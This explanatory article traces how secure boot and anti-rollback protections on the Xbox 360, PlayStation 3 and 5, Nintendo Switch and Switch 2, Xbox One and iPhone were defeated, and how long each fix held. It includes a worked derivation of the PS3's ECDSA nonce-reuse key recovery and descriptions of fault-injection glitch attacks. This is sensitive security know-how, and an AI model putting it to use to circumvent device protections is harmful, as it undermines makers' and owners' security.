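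The attack combined several weaknesses. *Breaking the console* (sergioprado.blog) lists a debugging connection that remained usable for a short time during start-up, a helper chip whose firmware secure boot did not check, and weak protection against rollback. The rollback weakness came from a special factory start-up mode. Hackers had found the mode in the summer of 2007, when it seemed useless. According to DeBusschere and McCambridge, Microsoft disliked the discovery and changed the mode, and the changed version let users bypass the fuses.

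The third condition had failed again, this time because the console skipped the comparison in factory mode, even though the fuses still recorded every update. The corrected bootloader, which had protected newly built consoles from the timing attack since 2007, had held for about two years.

The August 2009 update permanently closed this route on the consoles that installed it. It also burned a fuse in the bootloader's own row. Free60 explains that an owner cannot then return to an earlier bootloader, even with the console's secret key, because Microsoft's signature covers the bootloader's version number. Hackers had beaten a counter built from the same kind of fuses in the same processor in 2007, when they could write a valid version number themselves, but only Microsoft could write one for the bootloader.

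Owners who had not installed the update could use the attack once it came out, and Domke and Steil had advised everyone to skip the update. But Microsoft allowed only up-to-date consoles onto its online service, and new games required recent software. DeBusschere and McCambridge consider this pressure to update, together with bans for modified consoles, the best protection that modern consoles have. A determined owner can still modify a second console and keep it offline, but even a successful modification may mean losing access to the online service on that console.

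### The reset glitch

The new bootloader lasted two years. In August 2011 two hackers, GliGli and Tiros, published the reset glitch, a fault-injection attack. Briefly disturbing the processor's reset signal while the console checked the next piece of start-up software could make it accept software that should have failed. DeBusschere and McCambridge write that most people in the community had thought such an attack too difficult or expensive, and that GliGli tried it out of desperation. The equipment was cheap, and companies soon sold ready-made kits.

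Here the third condition failed in the chip, because the processor executed correct code incorrectly. Attackers could now remove the signature checks from the current system software and run it, so they no longer needed an old release with a hole in it. Anti-rollback is little help against this, because it only keeps out the maker's own old code. Even so, a commercial variant from May 2013 used the glitch to load an old hypervisor with the flaw that Microsoft had patched more than six years earlier.

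Microsoft could not remove the weakness with an update, because any new bootloader would run on the same processor. It released new bootloaders anyway to make the glitch less reliable, and hackers adapted each time. The slimmer model it had put on sale in June 2010 was also vulnerable, though to a different version of the attack. According to sergioprado.blog, only later hardware revisions solved the problem. The decisive revision was the Winchester circuit board, which appeared about three years after the glitch and shielded the reset signal from outside interference.

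The new board did not protect the tens of millions of consoles already sold. Hackers kept refining the attack on them, and in November 2021 one hacker published a version that did not need an added chip. The boot ROM of Microsoft's next console, the Xbox One, went about twelve years without a public break.

### Bad Update

Winchester consoles had no public break until February 2025, when the security engineer Ryan Miceli released an attack called Bad Update. It works on every Xbox 360 model with the newest system software, according to Time Extension's *You Can Now Hack Any Xbox 360* (2025). The owner needs only a USB stick and a game with an exploitable flaw, and a free trial version of the game is enough. Earlier attacks all involved opening the console. Even the *King Kong* attack did, because the drive had to be modified to accept a doctored disc.

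Bad Update took 10 to 15 minutes to work at first, and its effect disappears when the console is switched off. An improved release in August 2025 succeeded about 80% of the time, and Dubey (2025), in *Xbox 360 jailbreak gets easier with Bad Update 1.2*, describes two runs that took less than a minute each. Microsoft seems not to have patched the exploit. Free60's *Bad Update Hack* (2025) notes that the newest system software on 1 October 2025 still dated from November 2019.

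The attack targets the hypervisor, in which hackers had found only one software flaw before, the one from 2006. Miceli describes the search in *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 2*, on icode4.coffee. The hypervisor can run small pieces of code that Microsoft has signed, mostly to help with system updates. Miceli collected about 85 old update packages from the internet and extracted around 25 of these pieces. They typically had no version check, so a program could run them at any time on any version of the system software. Miceli chose to target one whose behavior looked exploitable.

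This is a small rollback problem that the fuses did not cover. The counters set a minimum version for the bootloader and the system software, but Microsoft had no way to retire an old piece of helper code whose signature was still valid. All four conditions held for the two counters, but the rule did not apply to everything the hypervisor would run.

An owner who has taken control of the console can use Bad Update to go back to older system software. ceilingtilefan (2025) warns in *Downgrading to Older Kernels/Dashboards with Xbox 360 Bad Update* that this will not bring back the 2009 attack, because there is still no way to downgrade the bootloader. So after almost twenty years, an owner can get around the system software's version limit but not the bootloader's. No one has publicly restored a burned fuse in either case.

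### How long the fixes held

| Fix | Introduced | Next public defeat | Life of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched hypervisor and first burned fuse | 9 January 2007 | 24 August 2007, timing attack | 7½ months |
| Corrected bootloader in new consoles | late 2007 | November 2009, factory-mode attack | about 2 years |
| New bootloader for existing consoles | 11 August 2009 | August 2011, reset glitch | 2 years |
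| Winchester circuit board | about 2014 | February 2025, Bad Update | more than 10 years |

The second row uses the date of publication, but the fix had failed some months earlier. Free60 knew of the hole by August 2009, and Microsoft had apparently found it by then too.

Microsoft's defences improved to some extent over the period the table covers. The 2009 update put the limit under Microsoft's signature, and the Winchester board dealt with a fault that software could not fix. But attackers also had less and less to gain. By 2014, anyone who wanted a modified Xbox 360 could buy an older one second-hand and fit a cheap kit, so there was little reason to spend months on the Winchester board. Miceli had looked for holes in the hypervisor nearly fifteen years earlier without success, and came back to it after seven years of professional security work, mainly because it was "the final boss"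 of a long hobby. The ten-year figure may therefore reflect how few people were trying to break the board more than how hard it was to break.

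## PlayStation 3, Nintendo Switch and PlayStation 5

None of the attacks on the Xbox 360 needed Microsoft's signing key. On Sony's PlayStation 3, which went on sale a year later, attackers worked out the signing key. On the Nintendo Switch, they got in through the boot ROM before any signature check had started. Somebody has also published keys from the PlayStation 5's boot ROM. Those keys probably cannot sign anything, although several news sites reported that the console was virtually cracked.

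| Console | Launch | Public break | Elapsed | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 3 | 11 November 2006 | 29 December 2010 | 4 years 1½ months | a way to compute the signing key |
| Nintendo Switch | 3 March 2017 | 23 April 2018 | almost 14 months | a flaw in the boot ROM |
| PlayStation 5 | 12 November 2020 | 31 December 2025 | 5 years 1½ months | boot ROM keys, apparently for decryption only |

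### The PlayStation 3's repeated number

Sony signed the PlayStation 3's most important software with ECDSA, a standard signature method. Each ECDSA signature requires a nonce, a number that the signer picks at random, keeps secret and never uses again, but Sony used the same number every time. As sergioprado.blog explains, this meant any two signatures were enough to recover Sony's private signing key. The hacking group fail0verflow revealed the mistake at a German hackers' congress in December 2010, in a talk called "PS3 Epic Fail".

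The algebra is short. Let *d* be the secret signing key, *k* the nonce, and *z* the fingerprint of the software, written as a number. All the arithmetic is modulo *n*, a large public prime, which means that only the remainder after dividing by *n* counts. A signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*. The signer derives *r* from *k* alone and computes *s* as

s = (z + r·d) / k  (mod n)

Everyone can see *r*, *s* and *z*, but not *d* or *k*. One signature therefore gives one equation with two unknowns, which is not enough to find either. A second signature with a fresh nonce adds an equation but also a third unknown. If the signer reuses *k*, however, *r* stays the same too, and there are two equations for two unknowns:

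s₁ = (z₁ + r·d) / k

s₂ = (z₂ + r·d) / k

Subtracting one from the other removes *d* and gives the nonce:

k = (z₁ − z₂) / (s₁ − s₂)

Putting *k* back into the first equation gives the key:

d = (s₁·k − z₁) / r

In an example with *n* = 23, two fingerprints, 10 and 4, are signed with *r* = 3, and the signatures are *s*₁ = 20 and *s*₂ = 5. Then *k* = (10 − 4)/(20 − 5) = 6/15, which is 5 modulo 23 because 15 × 5 = 75 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 23. The key is (20 × 5 − 10)/3 = 30, which is 7 modulo 23. The calculation takes the same number of steps with a real *n*, which has dozens of digits.

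The mistake stayed hidden for four years partly because Sony encrypted the signatures, so outsiders had to break other protections before they could compare two of them. *The Sony PlayStation 3 hack deciphered* (Borza, 2011) describes a series of attacks, each using what the hackers had learned from the one before. An early attack disturbed the console's memory bus, which connects the processor to its memory, to take control of the operating system.

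### Why a perfect counter could not help

Attackers who have the signing key can bypass anti-rollback even when the fuses are intact and the version check works correctly, because they also choose the version number. If the minimum is 50, they can label their own code 51, or give it the highest number the format allows so that no later increase in the minimum blocks it. They can also re-sign an old, flawed release under a new number.

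Raising the minimum is therefore useless, and the maker has to make its devices stop trusting the key. Sony could do this only in part. George Hotz, a hacker already known for work on the iPhone, published the key within days of the talk. Sony sued in January 2011 and settled that spring, but a lawsuit could not make the number secret again. (Borza counts Hotz as a member of fail0verflow, but Hotz was working separately.)

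In late January 2011, Sony released an update that introduced new signing keys and used properly random nonces. But every game already in the shops was signed with the old key, and customers expected those games to keep working. The compromised key was also part of the root of trust, which made it hard to revoke, according to sergioprado.blog. Consoles whose owners refused the update still accepted anything signed with the old key.

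More of the repaired system's keys were exposed in October 2012. A commenter on a post by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2012) said that these keys opened the last layer of encryption that Sony could change remotely. Sony's later hardware resisted attack for longer. PlayGround.ru's *Хакеры нашли ключ загрузчика PS3* ("Hackers have found the PS3 bootloader key") reported in 2026 that researchers had extracted a key that had been out of reach for almost 20 years. The key may lead to full custom firmware (altered system software that stays installed) on the console's last two designs, the Slim 3000 and the Super Slim. Owners of the older designs have been able to install such firmware since 2011.

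### Whether Linux protected the PlayStation 3

Four years is a long time compared with the thirteen months that the Xbox 360's secure boot lasted. In the same talk, fail0verflow attributed the PS3's longevity less to Sony's engineers than to OtherOS, a feature that had let owners install Linux from the start. The group argued that the people most capable of breaking a console mostly want to run their own software on it, and that pirates then reuse their work. On this account, the most capable people had no reason to attack as long as Sony allowed Linux.

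Sony left OtherOS out of the slimmer model it launched in September 2009, and removed it from older consoles with an update on 1 April 2010. The signing key lasted only nine months after that update. Readers commenting on Schneier's post also linked the attacks to the loss of Linux.

The timing is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. Hotz announced the memory-bus attack in January 2010, when older consoles still had OtherOS, and he started the attack from Linux running on the console. Sony cited security when it removed the feature. OtherOS may have reduced the number of people who wanted to attack the console while making an attack easier for those who did. In August 2010, dealers began selling a USB device that let the console run copied games and also let researchers see much more of the system. Any of these events could have brought the December discovery forward.

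Even so, the argument weakens the PlayStation 3 as evidence of strong security. Sony's signatures were flawed for years while relatively few skilled people were looking for a way in. Sony probably increased their number by removing a feature.

### The Switch's boot ROM

Nintendo built the Switch around the Tegra X1, a chip that Nvidia also sold for other devices. In April 2018 Kate Temkin and the ReSwitched team disclosed fusée gelée, a flaw in the chip's boot ROM. In its USB recovery mode, the boot ROM failed to check the length of the data it received, so an oversized message could overwrite the memory that determined what the processor did next. An attacker could then run code before the boot ROM verified any signatures.

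The attack needed no soldering and hardly any equipment, so the first public break and the first cheap, repeatable one came almost together. On the Xbox 360 they were years apart. The first secret break of the Switch came somewhat earlier. fail0verflow had found the same flaw independently and showed a Switch running Linux in February 2018.

Nintendo used eFuses for anti-rollback, and its updates burned more of them over time. On the affected consoles they gave no protection because of the order in which things happen at start-up:

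1. The boot ROM runs, and an attacker can take over here through the recovery mode.
2. Nintendo's bootloader counts the burned fuses and compares the number with the one its own version expects.
3. The operating system starts.

An attacker who takes control at the first boot step can skip or replace the second, which is the only program that checks the fuses. The fuses still record every update, but the owner can start an old release, a modified new one or Linux. Putting the check in the boot ROM would not have helped, because the recovery mode gave the attacker control before the boot ROM checked anything. The attacker did not need Nintendo's signing key, which remained secret.

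Nintendo had sold 17.79 million consoles by 31 March 2018, according to its annual results, and practically all of them had the flaw. The Tegra X1 has a small set of fuses for correcting mistakes in its boot ROM, but Temkin explained at the time that the factory locks them before the console leaves, so Nintendo could not repair the consoles it had already sold. Leaving the fuses unlocked would have let Nintendo fix the flaw, but it would also have let attackers alter the boot ROM.

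Nintendo could use those fuses on new consoles, and corrected units began to appear in shops in mid-2018. A redesigned version of the chip, known as Mariko, followed in August 2019. Nobody has published a comparable programming flaw in either, but in mid-2020 a group called Team Xecuter began selling add-on chips that used fault injection to bypass the start-up checks of both. The factory correction lasted about two years, and the redesigned chip less than one.

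The new attack was harder to carry out, because somebody had to solder an add-on chip into the console. It also exposed the chip's sellers to prosecution. American authorities charged three members of Team Xecuter in October 2020, and one of them, Gary Bowser, received a 40-month prison sentence. The prosecution removed a supplier, but the consoles remained vulnerable, and by 2023 hobbyists had published a replacement for the chip that ran on a circuit board costing a few dollars.

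### Switch 2 at the end of 2026

Nintendo launched the Switch 2 on 5 June 2025. The first serious public defeat of its security came more than sixteen months later, on 22 October 2026, and did not affect secure boot.

*Nintendo Doubles Down on Switch 2 Security* (De Meo, 2026) reported in July that a developer called Gezine had found an exploit that worked offline on every firmware version. It ran in userland, where ordinary programs have few privileges. In October the security researcher Sammy Hajhamid released ns2jb, a jailbreak (a way to run software the maker has not approved) that went further. It started from SmileBASIC 4, a programming tool that Nintendo sold in its online shop, and it worked on the newest firmware.

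Hajhamid developed the exploit with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit* (Doolan, 2026) reports that Codex also altered a Switch 2 game, *Mario Kart World*, to demonstrate the result. If AI agents can do much of this work, a console's owner may need less expertise to attack it than any of the earlier hackers did.

Harper (2026), in *Nintendo Switch 2 Defenses Shattered By First Jailbreak Without A Modchip*, notes that none of the jailbreak's altered code remains once the owner switches the console off. Parreno (2026), in *Nintendo's Switch 2 Console Has Been Jailbroken In Record Time*, notes that it also could not run copied games. The "record time" in Parreno's headline is wrong even among Nintendo consoles, since attackers broke the original Switch's boot ROM security less than fourteen months after launch.

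Nintendo withdrew SmileBASIC 4 from sale and closed the hole on 10 November with version 23.5.0, nineteen days after the release. Doolan quotes the developer OatmealDome as saying that exploits in individual games still worked but that an attacker could no longer "escape" from the game to the rest of the system. No update could have achieved this on the original Switch, whereas the 2026 flaw was in software Nintendo could replace.

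No public break of the Switch 2's boot ROM or version check is known, so its secure boot is a censored case at eighteen months. That is only a few months longer than the original Switch lasted, and too short to show that the new design is better.

### What leaked from the PlayStation 5

Late on 31 December 2025, PlayStation security researchers began discussing numbers that someone had published as the PlayStation 5's boot ROM keys, according to IBTimes UK's *PS5 Jailbreak Now Possible After ROM Keys Leak*. Boot ROM keys are part of the console's processor, so Sony cannot change them in consoles it has already sold. The CyberSec Guru's *PS5 ROM Keys Leaked* (2026), a blog post that much of the later coverage relied on, called the leak a hardware-level vulnerability that no update could patch. HotHardware's *Sony Faces Unpatchable PS5 Jailbreak Threat After ROM Keys Leak* said that the console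 had "essentially been cracked".

How serious the leak is depends on what the keys do. A console's start-up can involve three kinds.

| Key | Who has it | What a person who obtains it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Decryption key | the maker and every console | read the bootloader and look for flaws in it |
| Public verification key | anyone | check the maker's signatures |
| Private signing key | the maker only | sign any code under any version number |

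Many reports did not distinguish between these. IBTimes UK wrote that the leaked keys verify every stage of start-up, and TechSpot wrote that they verify the bootloader's digital signature. Readers could easily conclude that Sony had lost the same kind of key as in 2010. But consoles verify signatures with a public key, so publishing the leaked keys would hardly matter if they did only that.

The leaked PlayStation 5 keys are probably decryption keys. Commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, pointed out that every PlayStation 5 must contain such a key to start, so somebody could have extracted it from a console without breaking into Sony. With the key, an attacker can decrypt the bootloader and read its code. The attacker can also change the code and encrypt it again, but the change invalidates Sony's signature, so the console will refuse to run it. Gfinity Esports' *The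 PS5 Inches Closer to a Full Jailbreak* and Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* both explained this correctly and said that the leak did not amount to a jailbreak.

An attacker who extracts a secret from a console can forge a code if the console uses that same secret to create and check it, as the Xbox 360 did with its version record. Nobody has published evidence that the PlayStation 5's bootloader relies on such a secret instead of a signature. Sony had not commented when Tom's Hardware reported the leak.

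Decryption keys are still useful to attackers. Attackers had to read the PlayStation 3's encrypted files before they could find its repeated nonce, and decrypting the PlayStation 5's bootloader could reveal a mistake that nobody outside Sony has seen. Sony could then fix the mistake with an update and use anti-rollback to block a return to the flawed version.

Attackers may also have had this advantage for years. In November 2021, just under a year after the PlayStation 5's release, fail0verflow announced that it had obtained the console's root keys and said they were all symmetric. A symmetric key both encrypts and decrypts, so the description fits decryption keys but not a private signing key. The group did not publish the keys or its method. Schneier (2021), in *Hacking the Sony Playstation 5*, connected the case to his 1999 paper with Adam Shostack on smart cards, which also hold secrets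 that their makers want to keep from the people carrying them. The keys stayed secret for less than a year judging by the announcement, or for five years judging by the public leak.

### The PlayStation 5 since the leak

HotHardware expected the leaked keys to lead to custom firmware "soon enough". Eleven months later, hackers had released powerful new jailbreaks, but news reports did not trace any of them to the keys. The jailbreaks worked only on some firmware versions, which is typical of attacks on the operating system. An attack that defeated the boot ROM would keep working whatever firmware Sony installed afterwards, as one did on the Switch.

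Among attacks on the console's operating system before the leak, sergioprado.blog lists a chain of five flaws in the handling of Blu-ray discs and an attack called Byepervisor, which defeated the hypervisor on the earliest firmware versions. The pace changed in the autumn of 2026. In late September hackers released Relapse, which could prepare a console to run unapproved software in less than a minute. TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (2026) reported that Relapse worked on most versions except 14.00, which Sony had released about two weeks earlier. Harper (2026), in *Sony Patches PS5 Again*, puts the cutoff slightly earlier, at version 13.60.

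On 20 October, Campbell (2026) described a video of an apparent exploit of the kernel, the core of the operating system, on the newest firmware (*The latest PlayStation firmware may have already been cracked*). Sony had a strong commercial reason to respond quickly, because *Grand Theft Auto 6* was due in November. It then issued four updates in six weeks. VGC's *Sony updates PS5 firmware for the fourth time in six weeks* (2026) lists the dates.

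| Firmware | Released | What hackers reported |
|---|---|---|
| 14.10 | by 20 October 2026 | video of an apparent kernel exploit |
| 14.20 | 21 October | a limited userland exploit the same day |
| 14.22 | 2 November | none noted |
| 14.23 | 18 November | a finished but unpublished jailbreak, late November |
| 14.40 | 3 December | none yet |

Most of these are announcements, which are easier to make than working releases. According to VGC, the jailbreaks available at the start of December reportedly worked only on older firmware. The claim about 14.23 came from a hacker called Jordy, who has some credibility because Sony paid $50,000 in September for an earlier vulnerability report. According to GamesRadar+'s *New PS5 system update arrives days after hacker teases new jailbreak*, the hacker planned to wait for Sony to patch the flaw before publishing, but to publish anyway if Sony had not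 patched it by 1 January. If the claim is true, the hacker privately defeated the fixes in 14.23 in less than two weeks, even if the exploit is published later.

Jordy warned owners who wanted a jailbreak not to update past version 14.23, and to go no higher than 14.00 if they were at or below it. This advice would be pointless if owners could return to an older version after updating, which suggests that the PlayStation 5's anti-rollback still works, a year after the leak and six years after launch. On this evidence, its secure boot and anti-rollback are both censored cases. The secure boot of the PlayStation 4, on sale since 2013, is another, since sergioprado.blog finds no widely documented break of its root of trust.

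Owners get around anti-rollback by refusing updates. Sony gave them a reason to update by requiring version 14.23 for *Grand Theft Auto 6*, but a jailbreak can alter the software that enforces this requirement. TechSpot reported that consoles jailbroken with Relapse could apparently run *Marvel's Wolverine*, which had come out two weeks before the jailbreak. It also found that most consoles then in shops still had firmware old enough for Relapse, so buyers could use the jailbreak without rolling back the firmware.

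## Xbox One, unbroken in public for twelve years

Microsoft launched the Xbox One on 22 November 2013, and nobody publicly broke its secure boot until March 2026, more than twelve years later. Dave Weston, Microsoft's director of operating-system security, called the console "the most secure product Microsoft has ever produced", according to OpenCritic's *The Xbox One, Once Dubbed Microsoft's "Most Secure Product Ever"*. People who follow console hacking disagree about how much the console's engineering protected it and how much it went unbroken because few people were interested in breaking it.

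### What Microsoft trusted

Much of what outsiders know about the design comes from Tony Chen, who described it at two conferences in 2019. Chen is an engineer who moved to Xbox security in 2011 and worked with AMD on the console's chip, according to his Microsoft staff profile, *Tony Chen*. The summary of one talk, *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen, 2019), says that the Xbox One and the PlayStation 4 had both gone nearly six years without a hack that enabled piracy or cheating. That overstated the PlayStation 4's record, since Kotaku dates its jailbreak to 2016 at the latest.

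An engineer from the firmware company 3mdeb attended the other talk. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* starts by explaining that console makers sell the hardware below cost and earn the money back on games, so they have to plan for an owner who wants to pirate games or cheat online. That owner can open the case, attach equipment to any pin and swap any part for an imitation.

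Chen's team therefore trusted only the processor die, the piece of silicon inside the main chip, whose circuits were too small to alter at a reasonable price. The team assumed that anything the processor read from flash storage, the hard drive or working memory could be forged. Attackers had broken into the Xbox 360 using a separate chip whose firmware secure boot did not check.

A small security processor starts before the main processor, manages secure boot, enforces anti-rollback, and uses fuses to revoke old code. 3mdeb calls it a separate chip, but The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years* places it in a corner of the main die, which fits the rule that nothing outside the die can be trusted.

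### Keys that change with the version

Microsoft tied the Xbox One's encryption keys to the software version to deal with owners who refuse updates, as some PlayStation 5 owners do. Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk, describes a "morphing key tree" that covers the system firmware, the hypervisor and the layers above. Taking over one version of these does not let an attacker decrypt or run later updates and games.

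According to 3mdeb, the console's most important key, the global key, is available only while the boot ROM runs. Later stages get the keys they need, and each key disappears when its stage ends.

Suppose an attacker takes control of the hypervisor in version 10 of the system software and reads every key in memory. A new game requires version 11. The secret needed to derive version 11's keys became inaccessible early in startup, so the attacker cannot decrypt the game. Altering the software that enforces the update would not help, because the console would still lack the key.

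The scheme can't protect the boot ROM, which never changes. According to The CyberSec Guru, Chen said a bug there was the only software mistake Microsoft could not recover from. Chip vendors normally write such code, but Microsoft wrote its own, as Mike Hearn explains in a comment on the Hacker News thread *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*. The program is only about 19 kilobytes, and Hearn says it has no bugs.

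The engineers also prepared for fault injection, which had defeated the Xbox 360 in 2011. They removed access to the reset signal that the 2011 attackers had used and switched off the diagnostic messages that reveal how far start-up has progressed. They added pauses of random length, so that an attacker would not know when to inject a fault, and checks that no step had been skipped. They divided the boot ROM's work into compartments, so that an error in one would not expose the rest.

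### The $600 attacker

Chen said the console's defenses should make modifying it cost more than ten games, or about $600. Above that price, people would do better to buy the games.

The designers deliberately left some attacks out of their threat model. 3mdeb reports that invasive methods, which open up the chip, would get past almost any protection. The designers assumed that an attacker would not spend thousands of dollars on the tools chip manufacturers use for analysis. That is a reasonable assumption about someone pirating games, but not about a government.

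The $600 is best read as a price per console, which makes the target harder to meet than it looks. If a laboratory spends $1 million developing an attack and 100,000 owners use it, the development costs each of them $10. The target holds only if the attack also requires expensive work on every console. A secret shared by all consoles is therefore a weak point, because a laboratory needs to extract it only once. Microsoft limited that danger by requiring valid signatures as well as encryption, so a decryption key alone would not be enough to run altered code.

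### Bliss

The security researcher Markus Gaasedelen, known for earlier work on the original Xbox of 2001, began working on the Xbox One's boot ROM in early 2024. He had never carried out a fault-injection attack before. He presented the result, which he named Bliss, at the RE//verse conference in March 2026.

Bliss disturbs the chip's power supply twice during one start-up. The first fault removes the boot ROM's compartments, and the second lets Gaasedelen's own code take over. This happens before the chip has transformed its keys or checked for revoked code, so he could decrypt all the later stages and run unsigned software at every level. As on the Nintendo Switch, the attack bypassed the anti-rollback fuses and left them intact. Unlike the Switch's boot ROM, the Xbox One's contained correct code, but the faults made the chip execute it incorrectly. Gaasedelen called Bliss a "god mode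 hardware hack that cannot be patched" (quoted in Pure Xbox, 2026).

The invasive methods that Chen's team had set aside may have contributed. The boot ROM's code never leaked, but Hearn says somebody recovered it by imaging the chip under an electron microscope and converting the images into bits. According to The CyberSec Guru, Gaasedelen used AI to write emulators, programs that imitate the boot ROM and the parts around it, and practiced attacks on them. He could hardly have imitated the boot ROM without its code. If he used the recovered code, then expensive laboratory work that somebody did once helped with the cheaper kind of attack that Microsoft had tried to prevent.

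Published accounts disagree about how often Bliss succeeds. The Daily Perspective's *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Falls After 12 Years* (2026) puts it at roughly one attempt in a million, which could take days. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One* says about one in 10,000. The CyberSec Guru says the attack works within one to 30 minutes. These can't all describe the same thing, because a million attempts in half an hour would require more than 500 restarts a second.

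The difference probably depends on whether a figure describes developing the attack or using it. Semiconductor Engineering says that finding reliable settings took millions of automated runs, and that its figure applies once an attacker has those settings. The Daily Perspective is also the weakest of the three sources, because an AI system wrote its article, which wrongly states that the Xbox One outsold the PlayStation 4.

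For survival time, the difference between finding the attack and repeating it matters more than the exact success rate. Finding it took one expert about two years and wore out several of his storage chips. Repeating it takes soldering and inexpensive parts, according to The CyberSec Guru. If so, Bliss probably already costs less than Microsoft's $600 target on the consoles it affects, at least in materials. Pure Xbox still considers it far too difficult for an ordinary owner. Hearn thinks somebody could build it into an add-on chip, which would make it a cheap, repeatable break like the one the Xbox 360 suffered.

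Microsoft could still keep altered consoles off its online service. An Xbox One normally proves to the service that it is genuine and running approved software, a form of attestation. Hearn says that an attacker who controls the boot ROM can hide the changes, but not the fact that the console is an original 2013 model. Microsoft could therefore block every console of that model, but this would also shut out honest owners.

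### The later models

Bliss does not work on the Xbox One S or Xbox One X, according to Pure Xbox and Kotaku. The CyberSec Guru reports that by the end of 2014 Microsoft had enabled glitch monitors, circuits that detect sudden drops in voltage, and that it split resets and security between two processors in the One S, the One X and the current Series X and S.

| Console | On sale from | Public break of secure boot | Survival time |
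|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox One, original model | November 2013 | March 2026 | 12 years 3 months |
| Xbox One S | August 2016 | none known | more than 10 years |
| Xbox One X | November 2017 | none known | more than 9 years |
| Xbox Series X and S | November 2020 | none known | more than 6 years |

The boundary may not match the model names exactly. Microsoft sold the original design until 2016, so original units built after the company enabled the monitors might also resist Bliss.

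The last three rows are censored cases, and nobody has reported a serious attempt on any of them. Gaasedelen suspects that an attacker could glitch the logic that reads the monitors, but he has no plans to try.

### Collateral Damage

In 2024 hackers published Collateral Damage, an exploit that took over the kernel of one of the Xbox One's operating systems, so The CyberSec Guru's claim that the console repelled every software exploit for twelve years is not quite true. The Xbox One runs its games and menus in separate virtual machines, sealed-off environments that a more privileged host system controls.

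A hacker called landr0id, who wrote part of the exploit, said in the Hacker News thread that it did not compromise the host and that he would not call it a proper hack of the console. The root of trust was untouched. But other researchers then obtained decrypted copies of games, which the exploit's developers had not expected. So the secrecy of the games, a large part of what Microsoft was trying to protect, failed about two years before secure boot did.

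### Why it lasted

*The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* (2026), a blog post, argues that Microsoft's best defence was "making a console nobody cared enough to spend months on". The post is careless with details, such as taking Bliss to be the hacker's name, but many people in the field make the same argument. Pirates could get nearly all the same games on a PC, and owners could pay $19 for an official developer mode that let them run emulators or their own programs without an exploit. The argument resembles fail0verflow's claim that Linux had protected the PlayStation 3.

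Neither incentive applied for the whole period. Microsoft opened developer mode to ordinary consoles only in 2016, after the Xbox One had gone unbroken for longer than the Xbox 360 or the Switch. *Halo 5*, one of Microsoft's biggest games of 2015, came out only on the Xbox One. Lower sales don't explain much either. The PlayStation 4 outsold the Xbox One two to one, but Microsoft still sold tens of millions of consoles, and whoever broke them first would have gained considerable prestige.

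Gaasedelen said in his talk that researchers had tried and failed to hack the console, according to Windows Report's *Xbox One Security Streak Broken After Console Reportedly Hacked*. He did not say how many tried or for how long.

It helps to divide the survival time in two:

survival time = wait before the successful attempt began + length of that attempt

The Xbox One lasted roughly ten years before Gaasedelen began his attack, and two more while he worked on it. The two years are a fair measure of the design's strength, or at least of how long one very capable person needed with 2024's tools, including AI. People disagree about the first ten. They are evidence of a strong design if skilled hackers spent them trying and failing, but if hardly anyone tried, a determined attacker might have succeeded in 2016 or 2017. The two explanations also overlap, because a reputation for strength discourages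 people from starting. According to the abstract of Gaasedelen's talk, most people called the console "unhackable", and he described breaking it as a task that many had written off as impossible.

The PlayStation 4 is the best comparison because it went on sale in the same month and attracted more hackers. They broke its operating system within about three years, yet its boot ROM has no widely documented break either. A boot ROM can therefore stay unbroken despite strong demand for a hacked console, perhaps because hackers who can get in through the operating system don't need to attack it. The Xbox One differs in its software, which gave hackers no comparable way in for more than ten years, even though they had good reason to prefer a software exploit to soldering. This is evidence that the Xbox One's design is stronger, but it would be better evidence if both consoles had faced equal effort.

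### What would settle the question

Records of failed attempts would be the most useful evidence, but hackers rarely publish them. If several experienced teams released logs of work on the Xbox One that they abandoned between 2014 and 2023, it would be much less plausible that the console survived because of low demand for a hack. Evidence of only a few half-hearted attempts would support that explanation.

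Another test would be to have the same people attack a different console with the same equipment. Gaasedelen's two years include time spent learning fault injection, and nobody knows how long he would need for a PlayStation 4.

Changes in demand can also help show whether low demand or stronger design protected the Xbox One, if the hardware stays the same. *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* (Barr, 2026) links the recent surge in PlayStation 5 hacking to Sony's plan to stop making discs for new games by 2028. Barr describes no equivalent surge for the Xbox, and writes that Microsoft has drawn less anger partly because it lets owners convert their discs into digital licences. Both explanations predict this difference, so a similar provocation by Microsoft would be a better test.

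The Series X and S may provide the clearest answer. They turned six in November 2026, and *Xbox Series X|S Estimated At 38M Sales* (Gilbert, 2026) puts sales at about 38 million, so they are not obscure. Attacking consoles is also taking less effort. Gaasedelen had AI write his emulators, and Harper reports that the hacker behind October's Switch 2 jailbreak worked with an AI agent and a spare original Switch. A console that survives because few people will spend two years of evenings attacking it becomes more exposed when an agent can do much of the work. If the Series consoles are still unbroken after attackers have had such agents for several years, lack of interest will be a much less plausible explanation.

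## iPhone: signing servers, boot ROM flaws and the Secure Enclave

The Xbox 360, Xbox One and Switch all use fuses inside the device to block old firmware. For the iPhone, Apple keeps the list of permitted versions on its own servers and must approve each installation of iOS, the phone's operating system. The earliest iPhones had no such rule. Apple signed version 2, but owners could freely go back to older releases.

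Jay Freeman (saurik), who ran Cydia, an app store for jailbroken iPhones, writes in *Where did my iOS 6 TSS data go?* that most makers only refuse to install releases older than the one already on the device. He says Apple thought this too weak for two reasons. An owner could keep reinstalling the same old version for years. And someone who took a phone out of a drawer after several releases could install any of them, including one with a known vulnerability, instead of the latest.

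### How Apple approves an installation

Apple (2026) describes the current procedure in its platform security guide, and Apple's *Secure software updates* gives the same steps:

1. The device, or the computer it is connected to, gathers a fingerprint of each part of the release, such as the bootloader and the kernel.
2. The device generates a random number that it will use only once, called a nonce or anti-replay value.
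3. Apple's authorization server receives the fingerprints, the one-time number and the chip's permanent identification number, which no other device shares.
4. The server compares the fingerprints with the versions Apple currently permits. If they match, it signs an approval that covers the fingerprints and that one chip.
5. The device stores the approval. Whenever it starts, it checks that the signature is Apple's and that the software and the chip are the ones the approval names.

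In short:

approval = Apple's signature on (fingerprints, chip number, one-time number)

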